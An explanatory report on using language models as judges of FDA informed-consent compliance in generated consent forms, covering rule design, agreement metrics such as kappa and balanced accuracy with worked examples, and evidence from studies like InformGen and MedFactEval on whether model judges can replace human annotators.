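# Language models as judges of regulatory compliance in generated medical text: agreement with human annotators and its limits

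## How a language model checks a medical document against a set of rules

Language models can draft medical documents, many of which must satisfy regulations. Checking a draft by hand is slow because a reviewer has to decide, for each requirement on a list, whether the text meets it. A second language model, called the judge, can do the same job. It receives the text and a requirement and returns a verdict, such as "met" or "not met". The model or system that wrote the text is the generator, the list of requirements is the rule set, and one decision about one rule and one text is a check. To find out how good a judge is, researchers compare its verdicts with those of human annotators who make the same checks.

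Researchers disagree about how far to trust a judge's verdicts. Some think a judge that agrees well enough with annotators can replace them, while others think it should only point a human reviewer to likely problems. Sceptics add that even high agreement with annotators doesn't establish that a document complies with the law.

In *InformGen*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) present a system of the same name that drafts consent forms for clinical trials. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to judge the drafts against rules from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

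### What a consent form has to contain

A consent form tells a person who is considering a trial what the study involves, what its risks are and what rights participants have. In trials that FDA regulates, the participant normally signs and dates the form, and an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews research on people, has to approve it first. The legal requirements are short. In eCFR's *Informed Consent of Human Subjects* (2026), part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, section 21 CFR 50.25 lists eight basic elements:

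1. a statement that the study is research, with its purposes, expected duration and procedures, and which procedures are experimental
2. reasonably foreseeable risks and discomforts
3. benefits that participants or others may reasonably expect
4. alternative treatments that might suit the participant
5. how far the participant's records will stay confidential
6. compensation and treatment for injury, where the research carries more than minimal risk
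7. whom to contact with questions or after an injury
8. the right to refuse or to leave without penalty

Six additional elements apply "when appropriate". They cover unforeseeable risks, the circumstances in which the investigator may end someone's participation, extra costs, the consequences of withdrawing, significant new findings, and the approximate number of subjects. Section 50.20 requires understandable language and bars any wording that makes participants appear to waive their legal rights.

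The elements of informed consent do not specify how much detail is enough. FDA's *Informed Consent* (2023), a guidance document for review boards, investigators and trial sponsors, explains what the agency expects for each element. The requirements it cites from regulations are binding, and the rest is advice. FDA defines "should" in the guidance as a recommendation, not a requirement.

FDA also has to weigh completeness against length. *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* (Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues, 2026) notes that consent forms meant to be clear have become increasingly long and complex. FDA suggests that a form that would otherwise be too long describe the procedures in general terms and leave the details of each visit to an addendum.

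### From guidance to a score

InformGen starts from the trial protocol, the plan of the study, which often runs to 50 to 100 pages. The system converts the protocol to text, cuts it into passages, and retrieves those relevant to the section it is about to write. Ordinary retrieval tends to miss details in long documents, so InformGen also extracts two tables, one showing when each assessment happens and the other listing the risks of each procedure. GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o-mini then drafts the section, following the trial site's template and citing the passages it used. As a baseline, Wang and colleagues ran the same two models with standard retrieval and only general drafting instructions.

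The team turned FDA's discussion of the elements into a table of rules, each with a name and a description, mostly in FDA's own wording, and assigned each rule by hand to a section of the form. The language model receives a rule's name and description with the drafted section and decides whether the draft follows or violates the rule. The compliance score is the number of rules met divided by the number checked.

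The full table has 32 rows. The evaluation covers the 18 rows from four sections that the team chose because it considered them critical and hard to write.

| Section of the form | Rules | What the rules cover |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of research | 2 | that the study is research; how many people will take part |
| Duration of involvement | 2 | expected length, with follow-up; number of visits and time needed |
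| Procedures | 5 | tests done only for research; randomisation, blinding and placebo; what is known about the product and its comparator; what participants must do; procedures during follow-up |
| Risks and discomforts | 9 | foreseeable risks; changes to usual care; privacy; discomforts; which risks to include; risks to other people; unforeseeable risks; unfinished safety studies; birth control and pregnancy |

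Those 18 rules draw on only two of the eight basic elements and three of the six additional ones. A draft could therefore score 100% without mentioning benefits, alternative treatments, whom to call after an injury or the right to refuse. The score also gives every rule the same weight. A draft that omits only the foreseeable risks gets 17 out of 18, or 94%, the same as a draft that omits only birth control.

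An automatic judge is appealing because the dataset holds 900 cancer trials, and applying 18 rules to each takes up to 16,200 checks for each version of the generator. GPT-4o judged InformGen's drafts nearly 100% compliant in most cases. The baseline scored 82% to 90% on procedures and 73% to 75% on risks, and it commonly failed to single out the experimental procedures. Annotators repeated the checks on 100 trials, and the team concluded from the comparison that GPT-4o is a reliable judge.

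### Rules of different kinds

The 18 rules differ in form, and some are plain requirements. The clearest is rule 1h, which requires the consent process to describe the expected duration of participation. A reader can check this by looking for a duration.

Other rows apply only under certain conditions. Rule 1g requires a description of follow-up procedures if the trial has a follow-up period, which anyone can check in the protocol. Rule 6a requires the approximate number of subjects "when appropriate". According to FDA, the additional elements are appropriate when the review board finds the information material to people's decision to take part. FDA gives the example of a small early trial, whose size might influence that decision. Whether rule 6a applies therefore depends on the board's finding, which may not appear in the draft or the protocol.

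Many of the rules are recommendations. Rule 4c, on the number of visits, and rule 1f, on matters such as diaries and dietary restrictions, both use "should". Ignoring a recommendation goes against FDA's advice without necessarily breaking the regulation, but it lowers a draft's score as much as omitting a legal requirement. Rule 1c combines a recommendation and a requirement under a single verdict. The form should identify tests that fall outside ordinary care, and it must identify experimental procedures as experimental.

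The oddest rows in the rule table are permissions. Rule 2e begins with a statement that the writer need not describe all possible risks, especially if that would overwhelm the reader. It's hard to say what would violate that. In FDA's guidance, the same sentence opens with a clause, missing from the table, that says the form does need to describe any reasonably foreseeable risks. Rule 2a covers that duty, but a judge that receives rule 2e alone gets the exemption without the duty it qualifies. The rest of 2e is advice to describe the likelier and more serious risks, and checking that takes medical judgement. Another row, on birth control, covers what sponsors "may want to consider" putting in the protocol, so it is meant for sponsors rather than the form's writer and is partly about the protocol rather than the form.

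### One paragraph, two rules

Suppose a generator writes this for the section on duration (the trial is invented):

> You will take the study drug for about six months. After that, we will check on your health once a year for two years. During treatment you will come to the clinic regularly.

Rule 1h covers active participation and, if appropriate, long-term follow-up. The paragraph gives six months for active participation and two years for follow-up, so the judge should return "met".

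Rule 4c is harder to judge. It recommends telling people the number of visits and the approximate time they will need, so that they can decide whether they are able to complete the study. The paragraph mentions visits, but it uses "regularly" instead of a number and doesn't indicate how long a visit takes. A careful reader would probably return "not met", while a more generous one might accept the yearly health checks as enough and return "met". The section scores 50% on the first reading and 100% on the second because of one vague word. "Seven clinic visits of about three hours each" would have removed the doubt about treatment.

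The judge receives rule 4c under the name "Consequences of Subject's Decision to Withdraw" because FDA placed its sentence about visits in its discussion of withdrawal. A judge that gave much weight to the name could fault the paragraph for not mentioning withdrawal, even though the description of rule 4c doesn't mention it either.

### Choices in building a judge

A judge can check the rules one at a time, or it can receive the whole list and return a verdict on each. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tests both arrangements and uses separate judgements for its main runs because of halo effects, in which a rater's good or bad impression of a text on one point tends to carry over to the others. Checking 18 rules separately takes 18 requests instead of one.

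A single request can still work well. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which deals with ordinary business text, a language model picked the better of two answers. On writing tasks, its agreement with annotators was 0.49 when it had no criteria, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.79 when the model graded the answers on every criterion in one request before giving an overall verdict. This is good evidence for spelling out the criteria, but it doesn't show that one request works better than several.

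The amount of text the judge reads also matters. InformGen ties its rules to particular sections, so the judge has less to read, but the relevant information may be in a different section. Rules 1f (procedures) and 4c (duration) both mention the number of visits. A form that gives this number only under procedures still informs the participant but may fail 4c.

In the main evaluation, GPT-4o could judge a rule only as followed or violated. Annotators could also choose "Partial Yes", and GPT-4o used the same three answers for the comparison with them. With only two answers, a half-met rule has to be counted as one or the other, and people and models may do this differently. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), model judges were systematically stricter than human experts about whether a text satisfied rubric items, probably, according to the paper, because the two interpreted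 partial fulfilment differently. A third answer identifies such cases, but someone still has to decide how to count them. In the invented paragraph, a "partial" on rule 4c could be worth nothing, half a point or a full point.

*Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models* (Shi, Luzuriaga and colleagues, 2025) used a finer scale. Human evaluators graded parts of consent forms as complete (3 points), incomplete (2), absent (1) or incorrect (0). A false statement therefore scores lower than a missing one, a distinction that a yes-or-no check for presence cannot record.

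A designer must also decide whether to give the judge the protocol. InformGen's compliance judge receives only the rule and the draft. Wang and colleagues count it as an advantage that the check needs no human-written form for comparison, since it can then run on any new draft. Without the protocol, however, the judge can miss violations of conditional rules. If a trial has two years of follow-up and the draft never mentions them, the draft looks exactly like a correct form for a trial with no follow-up, and rule 1g seems not to apply. Supplying the protocol would solve this but would add as many as a hundred pages to the judge's input.

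Some judges return only a verdict, while others, including those in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, add a written explanation. If the explanation identifies the sentence at issue, a reviewer can quickly confirm or overturn the verdict.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), on matching patients to trials, warns that a single judge can be sensitive to the wording of a rubric in borderline cases, even when the underlying policy stays the same. It therefore presents the same policy to the model in five framings and takes the majority vote. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), rewriting the unclear rules made judges agree more with one another but not detectably more with human experts.

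### Compliance and factual accuracy

If the protocol for the invented paragraph prescribed twelve months of treatment instead of six, the verdict on rule 1h would not change. The rule requires a description of the expected duration, and the draft would still have one, even though it would be false. Compliance in this sense means that the required item is present, and checking its factual accuracy against the protocol takes a different test.

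InformGen tests a draft's accuracy against key facts. For each section, GPT-4o extracts up to five facts from the human-written consent form for the same trial, such as the study's length in months or the number of visits. The judge then checks each fact against the draft, and the score is the share that the draft represents correctly. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* takes a similar approach to summaries of hospital stays, but clinicians choose the facts and several models vote on whether the summary includes them.

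A draft can score high on compliance and lower on factual accuracy. InformGen's drafts were close to full compliance in most cases, but on the 100 trials that annotators also assessed, its procedures sections got only 75% of the key facts right, compared with 30% for the baseline. Accuracy was as high as 90% in a further test on 20 trials, where people corrected the extracted tables before GPT-4o wrote the drafts.

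*Quality, readability, and information fidelity* reports a similar result for consent texts about treatment with targeted drugs, rather than about trials. Model-written texts scored higher than physicians' texts for covering the required elements, but they sometimes presented medically plausible inferences as established facts about the patient. Physicians' errors were more often omissions. A check for required items will therefore tend to favour the models, because it detects missing content but not inferences stated as fact.

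Key facts are only a partial remedy. Checking them detects a wrong duration if duration is among the five facts, and an omission if the human-written form included the item. A risk that the generator made up can pass both tests if it matches none of the listed facts.

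## How agreement between the judge and human annotators is measured

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of annotators and reported a true positive rate (TPR) and a true negative rate (TNR) for each section of the consent form. Other studies report agreement, F1 or Cohen's kappa. The same verdicts can score well on one of these measures and poorly on another, so readers learn little from a claim that a judge agrees with people unless they also know which measure was used and roughly how common violations were.

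### Four possible outcomes

All of these measures start from a confusion matrix, a table that compares the judge's verdict on each check with a reference label, the answer researchers treat as correct. The reference label usually comes from an annotator or a panel. Each check falls into one of four cells, depending on its verdict and its label.

| | Judge flags a violation | Judge passes the text |
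|---|---|---|
| **Reference label: violation** | caught violation (a) | false pass (b) |
| **Reference label: rule met** | false flag (c) | correct pass (d) |

A judge is lenient if most of its errors are false passes, which let defective documents through, and strict if most are false flags, which take up reviewers' time.

The simplest measures are shares of these cells:

- **Agreement rate** = (a + d) / (a + b + c + d). This is the share of all checks on which the judge matches the reference label. Some papers call it accuracy or exact match.
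- **Violation detection rate** = a / (a + b). This is the share of violations that the judge flags.
- **Compliant pass rate** = d / (c + d). This is the share of compliant checks that the judge passes.
- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of the violation detection rate and the compliant pass rate.
- **Precision** = a / (a + c). This is the share of the judge's flags that are real violations, which matters most to a reviewer who has to work through them.
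- **F1** = 2a / (2a + b + c). This is the harmonic mean of precision and the violation detection rate, and it's high only if both are high.

The agreement rate gives a false pass and a false flag the same weight. It would rise if a researcher added a thousand easy compliant checks that the judge gets right, but F1 wouldn't change because it leaves out correct passes.

### What "positive" means

TPR is the share of positives that the judge labels positive, and TNR is the share of negatives that it labels negative. In a compliance check, "positive" can mean either that the text violates the rule or that it meets it, and papers use both conventions.

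Swapping which class counts as positive swaps TPR and TNR. Agreement, balanced accuracy and kappa stay the same, but precision and F1 change, as Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy*. If "positive" means that the rule is met, precision becomes the share of the judge's passes that are compliant, d / (b + d), which is usually much higher than the precision for violations when most texts comply.

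Wang and colleagues discuss TPR and TNR for InformGen without specifying which outcome is positive. They describe GPT-4o as more stringent than the annotators, particularly on the purpose and duration sections, where TNR was noticeably lower than TPR. If "positive" means a violation, a low TNR means that the judge was strict and failed many compliant drafts. If "positive" means that the rule is met, it means that the judge was lenient and passed many violations.

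The word "stringent" suggests the first reading but doesn't confirm it. Where violations are rare, a judge can miss a large share of them and still be stricter than the annotators overall, because its false flags can outnumber its false passes. To avoid this ambiguity, the rest of this report uses "violation detection rate" and "compliant pass rate" instead of TPR and TNR wherever a study makes clear which is which.

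### A worked example with 299 verdicts

Few studies publish all four cells. *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does, although its texts are about healthcare companies' shares and aren't medical documents. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, wrote 300 short narratives describing market and company data, three for each of 100 companies. Its instructions prohibited outside knowledge and any category of data that wasn't a field in the input. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from the same year, then judged 299 of the narratives. It was instructed to look for four kinds of violation, one of which was mentioning a category of data that hadn't been supplied.

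A program, rather than a person, provided the reference labels by comparing the categories named in each narrative with the fields in the input. It found 79 violations among the 299 narratives.

| | GPT-5 flags a violation | GPT-5 passes the text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Program: violation** | 14 | 65 | 79 |
| **Program: rule met** | 0 | 220 | 220 |
| **Total** | 14 | 285 | 299 |

The measures follow directly:

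| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | (14 + 220) / 299 | 0.78 |
| Violation detection rate | 14 / 79 | 18% |
| Compliant pass rate | 220 / 220 | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | (0.18 + 1.00) / 2 | 0.59 |
| Precision | 14 / 14 | 100% |
| F1 | 28 / (28 + 65 + 0) | 0.30 |

An agreement rate of 0.78 is only 0.04 above what a judge would score by passing every narrative (220 out of 299, or 0.74). F1 for the same verdicts is 0.30 with violations as the positive class and 0.87 with compliant texts as the positive class.

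Cohen's kappa is meant to deal with the first of these problems. Some agreement happens by luck: if two people each toss a coin, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, the coins will match about half the time. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides the rest by the most that was available:

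kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and negative values are worse than chance.

Chance agreement is how often GPT-5 and the program would agree if they flagged narratives independently, each at its actual rate. GPT-5 flagged 4.7% of the narratives and the program flagged 26.4%. By chance, they would both flag 1.2% of the narratives (0.047 × 0.264) and both pass 70.1% (0.953 × 0.736), for a total agreement of 71.4%. The observed agreement of 78.3% is 6.9 points above chance, out of a possible 28.6, so kappa is 0.24 (6.9 / 28.6).

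GPT-5 flagged only 14 narratives, all correctly, so its kappa of 0.24 was the highest possible with that few flags. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting this maximum, which is calculated by holding each rater's totals fixed. Here it shows that GPT-5 disagreed with the annotators because it flagged too few narratives.

All 79 violations involve the same word in the same stock phrase, "scientific and regulatory event data is unavailable", where the input had no field called "regulatory", so the 18% doesn't measure GPT-5's general ability to catch violations. A human annotator might have accepted the word, and then many of the 65 false passes would have counted as correct. Still, GPT-5 treated the phrase inconsistently, flagging it in 14 narratives and passing it in 65. An analyst who relied on its verdicts would have put the violation rate at 4.7%, whereas the program found 26%.

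### What happens when violations are rare

A well-known weakness of kappa is that it can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the answers are the same. Kowalska and colleagues give an example in which two veterinary ophthalmologists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit to breed. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but 52 of those were "fit" and only one was "unfit". Kappa was 0.18. The team then altered the data so that the agreements split 27 to 26, and left the seven disagreements unchanged. Agreement was still 88%, but kappa rose to 0.77. In the original data, almost every answer was "fit", so chance agreement was 86%. Kappa measures only agreement beyond chance, and the seven disagreements took up most of the remaining 14 percentage points.

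The same thing happens in compliance checking, where a good generator makes violations rare. In an invented example, a judge that detects 80% of violations and passes 90% of compliant checks is given two batches of 1,000 checks each.

| | 2% violations | 30% violations |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 16 of 20 | 240 of 300 |
| Compliant checks passed | 882 of 980 | 630 of 700 |
| False flags | 98 | 70 |
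| Agreement rate | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Precision | 14% | 77% |
| F1 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The judge has the same error rates in both columns. Agreement is slightly higher in the batch with few violations, but kappa is lower by more than two thirds. A reviewer would notice the drop in precision. With 30% violations, about three flags in four are real. With 2%, the judge raises 114 flags, and 98 of them are false because it wrongly flags 10% of the 980 compliant checks. A judge that passed everything would have an agreement rate of 0.98 on this batch, compared with 0.90 for this judge, even though it would find no violations.

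Rarity also distorts the compliance score. In the batch with 2% violations, the true score is 98%, but the judge's verdicts give 88.6%. In the other batch, the true score is 70% and the judge's verdicts give 69%. If the batches came from two generators, the true gap of 28 points would appear as 19.6 points. Collot and colleagues derive that the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by Youden's J, which is the violation detection rate plus the compliant pass rate minus 1. For this judge, J is 0.7. The rule assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both generators' texts.

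Raw agreement and kappa differ by about as much in published results as in the invented figures. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including some frontier models from early 2026, on general tasks such as picking the better of two chatbot answers. On the most widely used set of comparisons, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. GPT-4o had a raw agreement of 0.83 and a kappa of 0.45. Part of that gap probably comes from ties, since the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie. On another set of answers, GPT-4o's gap was much smaller, with a raw agreement of 0.88 and a kappa of 0.75.

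*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of model judges. The median agreement rate was 0.83 in the 13 studies compared on that measure, and the median kappa was 0.78 in the 10 compared on kappa. These medians come from different sets of studies, so their closeness doesn't show that the two measures give similar values. One study that reported both had an agreement rate of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59.

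### Which measure to report

Researchers disagree about whether kappa suits unbalanced labels. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns chatbot replies to users with psychosis, prefers kappa to F1 on the grounds that kappa handles such labels well. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its labels are unbalanced, and instead reports raw agreement and two alternatives to kappa, PABAK and Gwet's AC1.

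Prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) is twice the agreement rate minus 1, so it adds no information beyond the agreement rate. AC1 estimates chance agreement in a way that keeps the estimate low when one answer dominates. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that AC1 varies much less than kappa as prevalence changes.

The steadiness of PABAK and AC1 isn't obviously an advantage here, though. On the batch with 2% violations, the judge that passes everything catches no violations, yet it has a PABAK of 0.96 and an AC1 of about 0.98, compared with a kappa of 0. PABAK and AC1 therefore hide missed violations, the failure that matters most in compliance checking. The working judge's kappa is low, at 0.21, because most of its flags are wrong.

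A low kappa can also mislead, because it may have different causes. *Measuring agreement between decision support reminders* compared the reminders that a cloud-based system and a local one issued to clinicians, and calculated kappa for each of 11 reminders. Kappa was 0.28 for the reminder about a recent high blood sugar result and 0.34 for the reminder that a blood pressure check was due. The PABAK values were 0.91 and 0.33, which imply agreement rates of about 96% and 67%. Kappa was low for the blood sugar reminder because that reminder was rare, and low for the blood pressure reminder because the systems often disagreed.

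That study also shows why a single agreement figure for a whole rule set is risky, since kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.90 across the 11 reminders. In the study of replies to users with psychosis, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 across combinations of judge and criterion, with an average of 0.66 for the three judges. A judge of consent forms could likewise agree closely with annotators on rules about duration but poorly on rules about risk, and a pooled figure would not show the difference.

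Collot and colleagues argue for balanced accuracy. They compare two judges on 1,000 texts, 83 of which contain a violation. Judge A catches 63 violations and raises 133 false flags, while judge B catches 47 and raises 69. Judge B scores higher on agreement (0.90 against 0.85) and F1, but judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75).

They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges for ranking five models by violation rate. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best judge 75% of the time, compared with 68% for the agreement rate and 62% for F1. This is a good reason to use balanced accuracy to choose a judge for ranking generators, as Wang and colleagues did, but a weaker one for choosing a judge to screen consent forms before use. Judge A's extra 16 catches come with 64 extra false flags. Whether that's a good trade depends on how bad a missed violation is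 and how long a false flag takes to dismiss, and balanced accuracy doesn't account for either.

Collot and colleagues also object that kappa measures consistency between two raters, when the aim is accuracy against a known truth. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* makes the same distinction in older terms, noting that agreement with a gold standard is often called validity and agreement between two raters reliability. Swapping the judge and the annotator in the table leaves kappa unchanged but turns the violation detection rate into precision. The detection rate therefore makes sense only if the annotator's answer deserves to be treated as the truth, which can't be established by a formula.

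Many papers describe kappa with words such as "moderate" or "substantial". Kowalska and colleagues call the cut-offs somewhat arbitrary, and their kappa of 0.18 for the dogs' left eyes is "slight" on one scale and "poor" on two others. The four counts are the most useful thing a study can publish. Without them, readers can still calculate every measure above from the violation detection rate, the compliant pass rate and the share of violations, but they can't calculate any of these three from kappa alone.

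### When "partial" is an answer

A third answer, such as InformGen's "Partial Yes", expands the table from four cells to nine. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) publish such a table in *Verifiable by Construction*. They asked language models clinical questions and required a word-for-word quotation from a medical guideline for each claim in the answer. DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash then judged how far the quotations supported each claim. This task has the same form as a regulatory check, since the judge compares a text with a requirement and may find it partly met.

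Two of the paper's authors labelled 70 claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. The team had chosen the claims by those verdicts (30 full, 30 partial and 10 neither), which affects how far the rates carry over to other claims. These are the results for annotator 1:

| | Judge: full support | Judge: partial | Judge: neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotator: full support** | 30 | 4 | 0 | 34 |
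| **Annotator: partial** | 0 | 26 | 2 | 28 |
| **Annotator: neither** | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| **Total** | 30 | 30 | 10 | 70 |

The judge and the human annotators agree on 64 of the 70 claims (91.4%), the sum of the table's diagonal. Given the row and column totals, about 27.7 agreements would be expected by chance, so kappa is (64 − 27.7) / (70 − 27.7), or 0.858.

Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement equally, whether the judge answers "partial" or "neither" where the annotator has "full support". Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily. In the quadratic version that Zhang and colleagues use, a disagreement of one step costs 1 point and a disagreement of two steps costs 4:

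weighted kappa = 1 − (observed penalty / penalty expected by chance)

The judge's six disagreements with annotator 1 are all one step apart, so the observed penalty is 6. The penalty expected by chance is about 67, which makes weighted kappa 0.911. The judge disagreed with annotator 2 on eight claims, one of them by two steps. Weighting raises kappa less for this pair, from 0.810 to 0.834.

Weighted kappa is just as vulnerable to lopsided ratings. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, two sets of ratings of the summaries' form matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point. Weighted kappa was still −0.11, nominally worse than chance, because nearly all the ratings fell in one category.

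A violation detection rate requires a yes or a no, and counting "partial" one way or the other changes the result, even though no one has changed a verdict:

| | "Partial" counts as a pass | "Partial" counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Violation detection rate | 8 of 8 (100%) | 36 of 36 (100%) |
| Compliant pass rate | 60 of 62 (97%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Precision | 8 of 10 (80%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
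| Agreement rate | 68 of 70 (97%) | 66 of 70 (94%) |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.87 | 0.89 |

If "partial" counts as a pass, the four claims that the judge marked down from full to partial support are no longer disagreements. If it counts as a violation, those four become false flags, and the two claims marked down from "partial" to "neither" are no longer disagreements. The number of violations also rises from 8 to 36, which splits the labels almost evenly, so kappa goes up slightly even though agreement goes down.

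The detection rate is 100% in both columns only because the judge was stricter in every disagreement. If the judge had instead given full support to four of the claims that annotator 1 called partial, the table would stay the same with "partial" counted as a pass. But if "partial" counted as a violation, those four would be false passes and the detection rate would drop to 32 out of 36, or 89%. A lenient judge can therefore appear to make no errors if the researchers count partly met rules as met. The TPR and TNR for InformGen's compliance checks are also based on three-way answers, so they depend on how the team counted "Partial Yes".

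## The case for letting the judge stand in for human annotators

A team that tests a document generator soon has more drafts than people can check. Wang and colleagues scored four versions of their drafting systems on 900 trials. With 18 rules per draft, that takes up to 64,800 checks. At a minute per check, one person working 40 hours a week would need 27 weeks to finish them all, and would have to start again whenever the team changed the generator. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes expert review as too slow and expensive for routine testing.

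People who favour replacing annotators argue that a model can handle the checks because each one is narrow. Checking whether a consent form gives the length of participation, for example, mostly takes attention rather than the experience needed to judge whether the form is good. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* applies this idea to hospital summaries by replacing the vague question of whether a summary is good with questions about particular facts. Experts use their knowledge to choose the questions, and the model only has to answer them.

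The realistic alternative to a model judge is usually one busy reviewer rather than a panel of experts, and that reviewer would also disagree with colleagues on some checks. The argument is that if the model agrees with experts about as well as they agree with each other, replacing a reviewer with the model shouldn't make the results worse, even though it makes mistakes.

### What InformGen's validation found

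Human annotators repeated GPT-4o's checks on 100 of the 900 trials, choosing from the same three answers. Wang and colleagues compared the two sets of answers, treating the human ones as correct, and made a similar comparison for the key facts.

| What GPT-4o judged | Sections | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with rules | Purpose, duration | TNR noticeably lower than TPR |
| Compliance with rules | Procedures, risks | TPR above 80%, TNR above 85% |
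| Key facts | Duration, procedures, risks | TPR 0.84 to 0.96, TNR 0.79 to 0.95 |

The results for the procedures and risks sections are the easiest to interpret, because it hardly matters which outcome counts as positive. GPT-4o either caught more than 80% of violations and passed more than 85% of compliant checks, or caught more than 85% of violations and passed more than 80% of compliant checks. These sections also have the more complicated rules, so they are a fairly demanding test.

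The results for purpose and duration are harder to interpret, because the low TNR suggests a strict judge if a positive is a violation, but a lenient one if a positive is a rule that the draft meets. Wang and colleagues call the judge more stringent, but their 2025 preprint, later published in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, doesn't define "positive".

The preprint also reports that both GPT-4o and the annotators found InformGen's drafts nearly perfect on duration and purpose, which allows a rough test. The purpose section has two rules, so 100 trials give 200 checks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that annotators found 10 violations, TPR was about 97% and TNR was 70%.

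| | Positive = violation | Positive = rule met |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Compliant checks passed | 133 of 190 | 184 of 190 |
| Checks that the judge flags | 67 | 13 |
| Compliance score from the judge | 66.5% | 93.5% |
| Compliance score from annotators | 95% | 95% |

If a positive is a violation, a low TNR means that GPT-4o failed many compliant drafts, so the compliance score it gave couldn't have been nearly perfect. The other reading, in which a positive is a compliant result, fits better. It is also consistent with calling the judge "stringent", since the judge in the right-hand column flags 13 checks and the annotators only 10, although it misses three real violations. The score doesn't settle the question, because the comparison may have pooled InformGen's drafts with the baseline's, and most of the false flags may have been on the baseline's drafts.

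The right-hand column also shows that the low TNR may rest on little evidence. With 10 violations, each one the judge misses lowers the rate by 10 percentage points. Three or four debatable checks could account for the whole result, and they would be very weak evidence of how GPT-4o treats violations in general.

The preprint doesn't explain how the team reduced three answers to two when calculating TPR and TNR, and "Partial Yes" may have been a common answer. In the main evaluation, where GPT-4o could choose between only two answers, the baseline scored between 73% and 90% on procedures and risks. On the 100 trials, the baseline's compliance on those sections was nearly half of InformGen's. The baseline also fell noticeably short on duration, though it had met those requirements in the main evaluation. The 100 trials may have been harder, but more likely, many half-met rules counted as met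 when GPT-4o had two choices and as less than met when it had three.

The validation is somewhat weaker because the annotators' answers support a judge with a "partial" option, while the scores for 900 trials come from a judge without one. The comparison doesn't show whether the second judge sorts half-met rules as people would.

The comparison between generators is much more reliable. GPT-4o and the annotators both ranked InformGen above the baseline on compliance in all four sections, and on key facts in all three sections where the team tested them. For key facts, Youden's J would be 0.63 even if the lowest TPR and the lowest TNR came from the same section. If the judge has the same error rates on both generators, it would then shrink a true gap between them but not create a false one. The 45-point lead on procedures (75% against 30%) is therefore very unlikely to be an artefact of the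 judge.

Wang and colleagues call GPT-4o a reliable compliance judge, but their data can't show whether it is as good as a person, because the preprint doesn't report how well the annotators agreed with one another. It mentions five annotators in its user study but doesn't describe their qualifications.

### A jury of models against a single physician

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* compares a panel of language models with a panel of physicians. For each of 30 hospital stays at Stanford, senior physicians chose three key facts, such as a new diagnosis, a change of treatment or a follow-up appointment. Two versions of a drafting system, one built on GPT-4o and the other on DeepSeek-R1, then each summarised every stay. Seven physicians read all 60 summaries and recorded whether each fact was present, making 1,260 judgements in total. Their majority vote provided the reference labels. Ten language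 models answered the same questions and also decided by majority vote.

To find out how well one physician would do, the team compared each of the seven with the majority of the other six and averaged the results. These are the kappa values, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper gives them:

| Summaries written by | Jury of ten models | Average single physician | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
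| GPT-4o version | 0.81 (0.66 to 0.92) | 0.67 (0.49 to 0.83) | 0.15 (−0.01 to 0.29) |
| DeepSeek-R1 version | 0.75 (0.59 to 0.88) | about 0.73, from the difference | 0.02 (−0.11 to 0.15) |

The team set a margin of 0.10 in advance and used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a substitute is worse than the original by more than the margin. The jury passed the test for both versions. It may well be better than a single physician on the GPT-4o summaries, although the interval for the difference just includes zero.

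The second pass is less certain than the reported P value implies. The paper reports a P value below 0.001 for both versions, but the interval for the DeepSeek-R1 summaries extends to −0.11, beyond the margin. A normal approximation based on that interval gives a P value of about 0.035, which would still pass narrowly at the usual 5% level. Wide intervals are expected because each version supplied only 90 checks.

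This is the best evidence for replacing human annotators in a medical task, because it measures the judge and the expert against much the same standard. But it supports using a jury of models, and InformGen relies on one model. No individual model agreed with the physicians as well as the jury did. Running ten models costs more than running one, but a jury of three (Claude 3.5, Llama-4-Scout and DeepSeek-R1) also passed the test, so the extra expense needn't be large.

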